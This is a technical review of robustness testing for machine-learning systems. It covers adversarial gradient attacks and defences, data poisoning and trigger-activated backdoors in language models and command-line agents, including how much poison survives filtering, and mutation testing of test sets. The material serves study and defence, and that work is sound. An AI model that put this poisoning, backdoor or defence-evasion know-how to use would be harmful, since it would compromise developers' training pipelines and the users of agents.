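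Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute when comparing models. That is reasonable for an average over many faults, with two reservations. First, a model that is better in general will do better on both sets of pictures, so the scores will correlate even if the artificial faults resemble nothing in nature. Correlating each model's drop from its clean score would remove most of this effect. Second, a high correlation doesn't measure the size of the drop, and a carmaker needs to know how often the system will fail in fog as well as which system fails least.

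Artificial errors in text can greatly exaggerate how much accuracy a model would lose to real ones. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), the language model LLaDA solved 37% of school mathematics problems with randomly swapped characters and 76.5% with real misspellings from a list kept by Wikipedia's editors. Much of the gap probably arises because the real misspellings left the numbers intact. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that models performed better with MulTypo's errors than with random ones that ignored the keyboard, possibly because their training text contained similar mistakes. People also found MulTypo's errors more natural. Readers of English accepted about 10 of 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors as human typing, compared with about 5 of 15 with random errors.

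Tools sometimes fail quietly even when no one injects a fault. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific tools in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* and confirmed 91 failures that produced no warning. The most common were missing data or fields and inconsistent searching, filtering or ranking. Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the interfaces that programs use to query the underlying services. Missing data also led to the most fabrications in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues. The audit supports injecting this type of fault, but an agent's failure rate in practice also depends on how often its own tools fail this way.

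A small sample of naturally degraded inputs can therefore keep a tester from relying on an artificial fault that behaves quite differently from the real one. With 200 such inputs and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error is roughly 5.5 points either way. That is enough to detect a gap as large as LLaDA's, but not a two-point difference between two models.

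## How to test against adversarial inputs and poisoned data

Nurminen and colleagues, like Chan and colleagues but unlike Narayanan, treat attacks as separate from data faults. They designed dpEmu to imitate typical faults and left out "an explicitly malicious adversary".

The disagreement over whether attacks count as data faults matters little for the software, because an injector can write any chosen change into the data, whether it imitates a broken camera or an attacker. It matters more for choosing the change. For an accidental fault, the tester estimates how often it occurs and averages the results over many random draws. An attacker looks for one change that works and can then use it every time, so an average over random draws is a poor guide to the risk. It is reasonable to count attacks as data faults as long as the fault model describes an opponent instead of a probability.

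### Goal, knowledge, access and limit

To describe an attacker, the tester has to state what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, which data they can reach, and how much of it they can change. These assumptions vary widely. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist adversarial inputs. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on poisoned web text and turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer.

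| | RobustBench's main test | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong answer | A harmful command whenever a trigger appears |
| Knowledge | Everything, including the model's parameters | Nothing about the model, its training or its deployment |
| Access | Inputs to the finished model | Text in the first stage of training |
| Limit | Each colour value may change by up to 8 of 255 levels | At most 0.1% of the training text |

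Testers usually assume the attacker has full knowledge of the system (a "white-box" attack), even if real attackers would know less, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once its design leaks.

The limit on how much an attacker can change an input is meant to keep the correct answer the same, so that a changed output is a mistake. RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each value separately, and an ℓ₂ limit, which caps the overall size of the change, √Σδᵢ², where δᵢ is the change to value i. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing all of them by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit, gives an overall size of 1.74, far above the usual ℓ₂ limit of 0.5. But that ℓ₂ limit allows an attacker to change a single value by half the full range, which the ℓ∞ limit does not.

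A model that resists one kind of change may fail against another. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness tests, reports an average gap of 23.5 points across ten models when it takes the worst result over several kinds of limit.

Neither limit suits most tabular data. A loan applicant might overstate their income but cannot easily alter a date of birth that the bank copies from a passport. The tester should therefore list the columns an applicant controls and the range of believable values in each.

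### One-step and iterated gradient attacks

Finding an adversarial input is an optimisation problem. Let *f* be the trained model, *x* an input, *y* its correct label and *δ* the change. The loss *L* is the penalty used in training, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker tries to

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) while keeping |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every value *i*.

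The attack uses gradients, as training does, but it adjusts the input to raise the loss instead of adjusting the model's parameters to lower it. Its gradient has one number for each input value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

The one-step method, known as the fast gradient sign method, calculates the gradient once. It then raises every input value with a positive gradient by *ε* and lowers every value with a negative gradient by *ε*:

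*δ* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

The one-step method is the best possible attack if the loss is a linear function of the input, but in a neural network the gradient changes with the input. For example, brightening one patch of an image might raise the loss up to half the permitted change, then lower it back to its starting level at the full change. The one-step method makes the full change at once, so it would not raise the loss.

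The iterated method, usually called projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps:

1. Start from the original image or a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient there.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone beyond the limit or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2, often dozens of times.
6. Start again from other random points and keep the most harmful result.

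In the example of the bright patch, steps of a tenth of the limit would bring the attack close to the peak.

Testers summarise the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. If a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 40 of those, its robust accuracy is 55%.

### Why noise cannot stand in for an attack

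A simple linear model shows how much the effects of noise and attacks can differ. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and answers "yes" if the weighted sum of the features is above zero. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.01.

Suppose a linear model has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each feature by 0.01. The attacker raises the features with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and together they add 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. If the signs of the changes are random, the total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The attack therefore moves the score 100 times as far as noise of the same size typically does. When all the weights have the same magnitude, this ratio is the square root of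 the number of features.

If an input has a score of −0.5, the attack easily changes the answer to "yes", but random signs would have to produce a shift of 50 standard deviations to do the same. Even in a million random trials, the largest shift would probably be only about 0.05. A tester who ran all those trials would conclude that the model is stable, which is true only for noise. Larger noise would not solve the problem, because each random change would have to be 100 times as large to shift the score by about 1.0, and changes of that size might spoil the input for any model.

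The attacker doesn't need to know the weights exactly. If the attacker has the right sign for 75% of the features, the shift is still 0.5. At 55%, it is 0.1, which is ten times the typical effect of noise. This is why an attack calculated on one model often works on a similar one.

One proposed explanation for adversarial inputs is that neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly over small distances. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) lists this among several explanations and credits it to a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. On RobustBench, a network with standard training classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.0% under attack.

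### How evaluations overstate robustness

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable on that input, but a model that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and Croce and colleagues warn that errors in evaluation often make the measured figure too high.

The simplest mistake is to test with a weak attack. An attack with 100 steps and five starting points needs 500 gradient calculations per image, or five million for a test set of 10,000 images, so testers are tempted to stop early. In a 50-image demonstration in RobustBench's software guide, a model scores 58% under a standard iterated attack and 54% under a stronger one. The gap is just two images, but a stronger attack can only move the estimate closer to the truth.

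Hidden gradients cause larger errors. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the model. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. The adversarial inputs still exist, because a change of eight levels can make a value round to a different multiple. To find them, the tester can keep the rounding when running the model but ignore it when calculating the gradient.

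Testing some defences requires an attack designed for them, called an adaptive attack. RobustBench lists several models built by adding a defence to an existing robust model. These additions appeared to help under the standard attack but not under attacks tailored to them, as this comparison of robust accuracies shows. The last row comes from the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

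| Added defence | Model without it | With it, standard attack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on the top-ranked model, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on an older model, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The attack on the first defence used the original model to calculate adversarial images, then tried them on the defended one. The attacks on MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, replaced the troublesome operation with a smoother one when calculating gradients. The apparent gain of one to five points disappeared in all four cases. Two of the defended models scored less than a point below the originals, a difference too small to show that the defence did harm.

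The same problem affects defences for language-model agents. In *AutoDojo* (2026), five defences almost completely stopped a fixed set of malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data, but adaptive versions of those instructions got past four of the defences.

### Standard attack suites and simple checks

RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, some of them gradient-free. Croce and colleagues cite a large study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all of the evaluations that researchers had published with their defences. Its results are comparable between models because everyone uses the same settings. RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it accepts, since some designs defeat standard attacks without being robust. It also invites adaptive attacks, particularly where AutoAttack flags its result as doubtful, and publishes the lowest robust accuracy found for each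 model.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticised the benchmark's standard settings. It found that simple detectors could recognise AutoAttack's images almost perfectly at the usual limit, and argued that the attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair point when a system has a detector and the attacker doesn't know about it. An attacker who does know can try to fool the detector and the classifier together, so the tester has to do the same.

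A few checks can catch many faulty evaluations. The iterated attack should do at least as much damage as the one-step attack, and an attack with full knowledge of the model should do at least as much as one without. If either is not the case, the defence is probably obscuring the gradients the attack uses. Robust accuracy should also collapse when the limit on pixel changes is very large. With a limit of 128 levels out of 255, an attacker can turn every image the same mid-grey. The model then has to give every image the same answer, so a score above 10% on ten equally common classes means the attack isn't working.

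Software can automate some of this. *Auto-ART*'s check for hidden gradients detected 11 of 12 known cases, although with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, are harder to automate. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones. AI agents have become far better at programming since those tests, which used models from early 2025, so adaptive attacks will probably come to take much less effort.

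Some models come with a proof that no change within the limit can alter certain answers. The proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. One such model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and a model with no guarantee can be much more accurate both on clean images and under attack.

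### Current robust accuracy and its cost

The figures below come from April 2026 copies of the RobustBench leaderboards, except for the ImageNet averages, which come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and cover 30 leaderboard models.

| Dataset and model | Limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best robust model | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
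| CIFAR-100, best robust model | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 robust models | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved a great deal since an influential 2018 model, which reached 44.04%. Most of the leading models use adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it to classify the altered images correctly. The best model was also trained on 300 million artificial images, but it still loses about a fifth of its correct answers under attack. The newest models in the top ten date from 2024.

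Robust models are usually less accurate on clean data. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same architecture and found an average drop in accuracy of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Papers on defences seldom report this drop. Bunzel also names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but it ranks second under the best known attack.

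Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on clean inputs depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose an ordinary model gets 95% of clean inputs right but no adversarial ones, and a robust model gets 87% of clean inputs and 53% of adversarial ones right. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 13% of inputs are adversarial, which would be extraordinary for most systems. If a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the robust model is the better choice once more than about 0.15% of inputs are adversarial.

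### Three aims of data poisoning

Tests for poisoned data need a separate measurement for each of the attacker's possible aims. An attacker with access to the training data may want to make the model worse overall, make it wrong about something in particular, or install a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger appears.

| Aim | What to measure | Effect on an ordinary accuracy test |
|---|---|---|
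| General degradation | Loss of performance on clean test data, compared with a matched clean model | Visible |
| Targeted errors | How often the model gives the attacker's answer on the chosen subject | Usually too small to notice |
| Backdoor | Behaviour with the trigger, without it and with similar phrases | None, unless the test contains the trigger |

The two gradient-based attacks that Zhu and colleagues compared with SAVAGE are designed to degrade a model's overall performance. To quantify such degradation in language models, Halder and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. A model that assigns equal probability to 20 possible next words, and none to any others, has a perplexity of 20. Halder's team trained models on text with different shares of random corruption and compared each with a clean model that had the same architecture,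 amount of text and training schedule. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned model has a perplexity of 21, the degradation is 5%.

The degradation grew roughly as *Cεᵃ*, where *ε* is the share of poisoned text and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Halder and colleagues prove that *a* would generally be 2 if the poison changed the training objective smoothly around the clean optimum. A tenth of the poison would then cause a hundredth of the degradation. Their fitted exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and during training. With an exponent of 0.8, for example, a tenth of the poison would cause about a sixth of the degradation. Testers should therefore measure the effect at realistic rates rather than extrapolate from high ones. Since the corruption was random, an attacker who chose the text carefully might do more damage.

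In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of text favouring one of two rivals, such as Citroen over Renault, to the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often each model preferred a new statement that favoured the chosen company to the same statement with the names swapped. Afterwards, they fine-tuned the models on clean conversations, as developers do to turn a language model into an assistant, and measured again.

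| Model and stage | Clean data | 0.001% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, before fine-tuning | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| 65 million, after fine-tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion, before fine-tuning | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion, after fine-tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

The clean models also slightly preferred the chosen company, so a tester who compared the poisoned models with a 50% baseline would overstate the effect. The poison clearly worked before fine-tuning, but afterward the larger model retained a shift of only two or three points. It retained 3.3 points at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, more than at 0.1%, which suggests that much of the remaining shift was due to chance.

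### Backdoors and the 250-document result

A tester needs at least three numbers to measure a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a phrase similar to the trigger on which the model behaves normally. If near-trigger accuracy is low, ordinary users may set off the backdoor by accident, and the developer is more likely to discover it.

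Anthropic and its partners designed their 250-document experiment, in which a trigger phrase made models produce gibberish, to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so 250 documents made up a share more than 20 times as large for the smallest models as for the largest. The experimenters also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds.

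The researchers gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the text that followed. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training. The backdoor also appeared after similar numbers of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text the models had processed in between.

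Producing gibberish is easy to teach, so the experimenters tried two other behaviours. They resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate, and the model still behaved normally without the trigger.

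The study leaves open questions about larger models, more harmful behaviours and how long a backdoor lasts. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in the language-switching model, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had been mixed in. The experimenters did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the full training of a realistic assistant. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, than gibberish.

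### Whether the poison survives filtering and later training

The 250 documents went straight into the final training set. A real attacker would first have to get them past the developer's filters, so this setup overstates the attacker's chances. Graf and colleagues estimated by how much, using reader comments as an example. They replaced comments in stored copies of web pages with their own text and ran the pages through a public filtering pipeline. About 72% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and the filters then kept only 5.5% of those pages. Because only 3.4% of all pages had comments, they estimated that an attacker could poison 0.13% of pages through comments.

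That is still about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the dataset they studied, so filtering makes poisoning harder but not impossible. The type of poison also matters. Some developers have a language model rewrite their training text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. The estimates come from one pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more strictly.

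Hu and colleagues tested how later training affects poisoned models. They first trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents through three more stages of training, using only clean data. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the harmful command when the trigger was present.

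| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that occurs naturally on the target's computer | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string that the attacker has to insert | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Their scores on ordinary tests matched those of unpoisoned models. After the first stage of training, for example, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one.

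Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every task, and the percentages in the table show the share of tasks in which at least one attempt produced the command. If all tasks were equally vulnerable, a score of 92.7% could mean that the agent produced the command in as few as 8% of attempts. This measure is suitable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but testers should also report the success rate per attempt.

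These results partly answer the question that the 2025 study left open. A backdoor that causes a harmful action can survive clean training, but it seems to need much more poison than one that produces gibberish. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times as many as in the earlier study, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4% of tasks with the rare trigger. With 50,000 documents, it did so on 0.8%. More poison should not weaken an attack, so Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to chance, since they trained only one model at each of these rates. Results also varied between seeds at the full poisoning rate of 0.1%, where the model used for this comparison issued the command on 20% of tasks, about double the average over three seeds.

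The two follow-up studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable after clean training, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models retained less of the poison. One possible reason is that a preference between two companies can affect many ordinary answers, so fine-tuning may change it. Clean training data never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them may do little to remove the backdoor. The studies also used different model sizes and measures, and nobody has yet tested both kinds of poison in the same models.

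Developers can test their pipelines by planting a backdoor with a harmless effect, such as a particular greeting, in an isolated copy of the training data. They should add the poisoned examples before filtering and include every later stage of training in the test. One team can then use the trigger to measure how reliably the backdoor works, while a second team tries to find the backdoor without knowing the trigger. If the second team fails, its methods would probably also miss a real backdoor of the same kind. Success is weaker evidence that the methods would catch a real one, because an attacker may choose a trigger that is harder to find.

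## How to judge a test set with injected faults

When one team plants a harmless backdoor in a model and another team tries to find it, the exercise tests the second team's methods more than the model. Mutation testing applies the same idea to a test set. The tester makes many versions of a system, each with one known fault, and counts how many the test set exposes. If a model trained on correct labels and one trained on 20% wrong labels score about the same on a test set, a high score on it is weak evidence that the training labels are correct.

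### Mutation testing in ordinary software

Suppose a shop's program gives a discount if the customer is at least 65. A mutation tool changes the condition to "more than 65", and the changed program is a mutant. Tests with customers aged 30 and 80 give the same results on both versions, so the mutant survives. A test with a customer aged exactly 65 gives different results, which kills the mutant. The programmer can see from the survivor which test was missing.

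The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original, so testers try to leave such mutants out of the count. If a tool makes 100 mutants, of which five are equivalent, and the tests kill 76, the score is 76/95, or 80%.

The method rests on two assumptions from a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers usually write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble their mistakes. The coupling effect is the claim that tests sensitive enough to detect all simple errors will also detect more complex ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites good evidence for coupling in ordinary software, including a study at Google in which tests written to detect mutants also detected real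 bugs.

Neither assumption necessarily holds for machine learning. A wrong label may come from an annotator who has never seen the program, and several faults often occur together in a real training script.

### Mutants of a trained model

The source code of a neural network is mostly a series of calls to a library. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) point out in *DeepCrime* that the network's behaviour depends far more on its training data, architecture and settings than on this code, so tests that run every line can still miss serious faults. Useful mutants therefore have to change the data, architecture or settings.

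A tester can inject faults before or after training. Altering the data or the training program and then training a new model produces a pre-training mutant, while altering the weights or layers of a finished model produces a post-training mutant. Pre-training mutants can imitate mistakes that people make, but each one has to be trained separately. Post-training mutants take far less computing, but they involve changes, such as shuffling a neuron's weights, that people don't make by accident.

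DeepMutation (Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced both kinds. Its data operators (rules for making mutants) duplicate, mislabel, remove or reorder training records, or add noise to them. Its program operators add or remove layers, or remove activation functions, the non-linear steps that let a network learn more than a weighted sum. Another group independently proposed post-training operators that year in a tool called MuNN.

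DeepMutation++ followed in 2019 and works only on trained models. Its eight operators for ordinary networks add random noise to weights or shuffle them; silence, invert or swap neurons; and add, remove or duplicate layers. Nine more operators apply to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

### Why killing becomes a statistical matter

In DeepMutation++, a test set kills a mutant for a given class if it contains at least one input of that class that the original model gets right and the mutant gets wrong. But two models trained on the same clean data also disagree on some inputs. If the second model gets wrong at least one input in each class that the first gets right, this rule counts it as killed in every class, although it contains no fault.

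Post-training operators add randomness of their own. In *MUFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) applied DeepMutation++'s neuron-inverting operator twice to the same classifier of handwritten digits. The accuracies of the two mutants differed by 44 percentage points. When they applied it once to each of two classifiers trained with the same code, the mutants' accuracies differed by 63 points.

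DeepCrime, the tool that Humbatova and colleagues built, adopts a statistical rule that two of them had proposed earlier. By default, it trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares the two sets of accuracies. The test set kills the mutant if both of these conditions hold:

- The difference is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05.
- Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by their typical standard deviation, is at least 0.5.

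If the original averages 99.0% and the mutant 98.9%, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, *d* is 1 and the test set kills the mutant. The rule therefore shows that a difference is detectable, not that it is important. With 20 runs of each model, a difference is significant only if *d* is at least roughly 0.6, so the p-value is usually the stricter condition.

The mutation score changes too. Most of DeepCrime's operators have a setting, such as the percentage of records to delete. Let *K*(test) be the settings at which the test set kills the mutant and *K*(train) those at which the training set does. The score for one operator is:

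mutation score = |*K*(test) ∩ *K*(train)| / |*K*(train)|

In an example from Humbatova and colleagues, the training set detects deletions of 5% to 99% of the records, but the test set detects only deletions of 25% or more. The test set's score for this deletion operator is the width of its range divided by the width of the training set's range, which is 0.74/0.94, or 0.79. Its overall score is the average over all operators.

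They chose the training set as the reference because a model is most sensitive to the inputs it learned from. This makes it a very demanding reference for data faults. If an operator deletes 10% of the records, the mutant never sees them, so its accuracy on the full training set may fall even if it handles new inputs as well as the original model does. A low score can therefore mean that the test set is weak or that the fault does little harm on new inputs. Before adding tests, a developer should check whether the surviving mutants perform worse on a larger sample of fresh data.

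### DeepCrime's five data operators

Humbatova and colleagues took their operators from three studies of real faults, whose evidence included developers' questions on Stack Overflow, issue reports on GitHub and interviews. They left out faults that crash the program, because any test would expose them. This gave 35 operators, of which DeepCrime implements 24. Nineteen of those 24 change the training program, for example by lowering the learning rate, replacing the loss function or removing a layer's activation function.

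The other five change the data. The last column of the table shows the effect of a 20% setting on an invented dataset with 500 records in class A, 300 in class B and 100 in class C.

| Operator | What it does | Effect at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Change labels | Gives some records of one class another label at random; the default is the most common class | 100 records of class A become B or C |
| Remove data | Deletes the same share of every class | 100, 60 and 20 records disappear |
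| Unbalance data | Deletes records only from classes smaller than the average | 20 records of class C disappear |
| Add noise | Adds random noise to some inputs, scaled to each input value's own standard deviation | 180 records become noisy |
| Make classes overlap | Copies records from the largest class and labels the copies as the second largest | 100 copies of A join the data, labelled B |

If the model predicts a number instead of a class, DeepCrime first sorts the records into three groups by that number. By default, the boundaries are one standard deviation above and below zero.

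In this example, changing 20% of the labels in class A makes about 11% of all labels wrong. Making the classes overlap leaves every original record correct but gives the model contradictory labels for 100 of them.

None of the five operators blanks out individual values or concentrates errors in a group defined by a feature such as age. The most harmful patterns that SAVAGE found were of this kind, so a test set could get a perfect score from DeepCrime and still fail to reveal the damage that a structured fault does to one group of people. A tester could check for this by adding such faults as operators and applying the same statistical rule.

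### Finding settings that are neither trivial nor unkillable

A mutant that almost any input can kill says little about a test set, and neither does one that no input can kill. DeepCrime therefore searches for settings near the boundary. For a percentage, it uses binary search:

1. Check that the training set kills the mutant at the harshest setting.
2. Try the middle of the range.
3. If the training set kills that mutant, continue in the milder half. If not, continue in the harsher half.
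4. Stop when the remaining range is narrow enough, for example five percentage points.

Suppose the training set can detect wrong labels once they reach 22% of a class. The search tries 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 18.75% and 21.875%, and the mildest of these that still produces a kill is 25%. Training the model 20 times for each setting takes 120 runs for one operator. If a parameter has a fixed list of options, such as the available loss functions, DeepCrime tries them all.

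Binary search relies on more damage always being easier to detect. That is reasonable for deleting records but not for every fault. Maurino's neural network, for example, almost recovered at a high fault rate. A search that starts from the harshest setting could wrongly classify such a fault as undetectable.

Humbatova and colleagues call a mutant trivial if, on average, at least 90% of the training inputs are ones that the original model gets right and the mutant gets wrong. In tests on five systems, with 13,400 trainings, only 13 of 670 settings were trivial, and 12 of those came from replacing the loss function. Neither changing the dropout rate (the share of neurons that training switches off at random) nor removing the validation set ever produced a killable mutant.

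Many of the remaining mutants were redundant, because inputs that killed a harder mutant also tended to kill them. For the digit classifier, 38 of the 75 killable settings were redundant. In a system that predicts steering angles, one mutant with 18.75% of labels changed was so hard to kill that it made almost all the others redundant. A tester with little computing time can learn more from a few hard mutants than from many easy ones.

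### Telling a strong test set from a weak one

A useful mutation score should fall when the test set gets worse. To check this, Humbatova and colleagues compared each system's original test set with a weakened one. For the digit classifier, they kept only the 4,813 of the 10,000 images that the model classified with full confidence. They then measured sensitivity, the drop in the mutation score as a share of the original score.

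| System | DeepMutation++ score, strong and weak set | Sensitivity | DeepCrime score, strong and weak set | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.059, 0.051 | 14% | 1.00, 0.12 | 88% |
| Speaker recognition | 0.085, 0.062 | 27% | 0.85, 0.47 | 45% |
| Steering angle | 0.198, 0.191 | 3% | 0.77, 0.00 | 100% |
| Direction of gaze | 0.334, 0.277 | 17% | 0.93, 0.62 | 33% |

DeepCrime was the more sensitive tool on all four systems. The digit result also shows why hard inputs matter. Nearly half the images remained, but the easy ones detected hardly any of the faults because the mutants also classified them correctly.

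The contrast between the test sets was extreme, however, and developers more often have to choose between two of similar quality. The full digit set already scores 1.00, so a better set could not score higher. The weak sets were also smaller, which may account for part of the drop. Comparing each weak set with a random sample of the same size from the strong set would separate the effect of size from that of difficulty.

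### Killing probability, coupling and similarity

Researchers also use mutants in place of real faults to evaluate other tools. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) used a mixture of mutants and real faults to compare programs that diagnose faulty networks. The best existing tool found only 31% of the recorded causes on average. The tools scored low partly because only the recorded causes counted as correct. The best recall rose to 61% when the experimenters also accepted other changes that repaired the model equally well. Results like these apply to real systems only if the mutants behave like real faults.

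To measure this, Ahmed and colleagues trained an original model and an altered one several times each and paired the runs. An input kills the altered model in a pair if the original gets it right and the altered model gets it wrong. An input's killing probability is the share of pairs in which this happens.

Let *m*(*t*) be the killing probability of input *t* for a mutant and *f*(*t*) its killing probability for a real fault. Ahmed and colleagues compare the two in these ways:

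coupling strength = Σ min(*m*(*t*), *f*(*t*)) / Σ *m*(*t*)

behavioural similarity = Σ min(*m*(*t*), *f*(*t*)) / Σ max(*m*(*t*), *f*(*t*))

The following example has four test inputs.

| Input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

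The coupling strength is 1.4/1.8, or 0.78, and the similarity is 1.4/2.2, or 0.64. Coupling strength measures how far the inputs that kill the mutant also expose the real fault. Input 4 exposes only the real fault, so it lowers the similarity but does not affect the coupling strength.

A very mild mutant can therefore have perfect coupling but low similarity. If the mutant's killing probabilities were 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, the coupling would be 1 and the similarity would be 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. Similarity cannot exceed the smaller column total divided by the larger, so it is always low for a mutant much milder or much more severe than the real fault.

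### How closely mutants resemble real faults

Ahmed and colleagues collected 86 real faults, each with a faulty and a repaired version. Of these, 67 were mistakes in training programs and 19 were faults in training data from the CleanML benchmark, such as missing values, outliers and duplicates. They used DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ to make mutants from each repaired version, then compared them with the corresponding real fault. They ran DeepMutation++ both with its default setting applied repeatedly and with increasingly aggressive settings.

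The table shows how often DeepCrime's pre-training mutants had the highest median score of the three sets.

| Source of faults | Number | Highest coupling | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML (data) | 19 | 79% | 74% |
| DeepFD (programs) | 25 | 60% | 80% |
| DeepLocalize (programs) | 18 | 44% | 72% |
| defect4ML (programs) | 24 | 75% | 71% |
| All | 86 | 65% | 74% |

Pre-training mutants were clearly the more realistic kind, but still not very realistic. For most of DeepCrime's operators, the median coupling was above 0.5, while the median similarity ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25. The typical mutant therefore exposed some of the same weaknesses as the real fault and missed many others.

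The data faults were the hardest to imitate. DeepCrime still had the advantage there, but similarity stayed below 0.4, whereas some program mutants came close to 1. Ahmed and colleagues blame the operators, which only partly reproduce the ways data go wrong. For example, DeepCrime has no operator for missing values.

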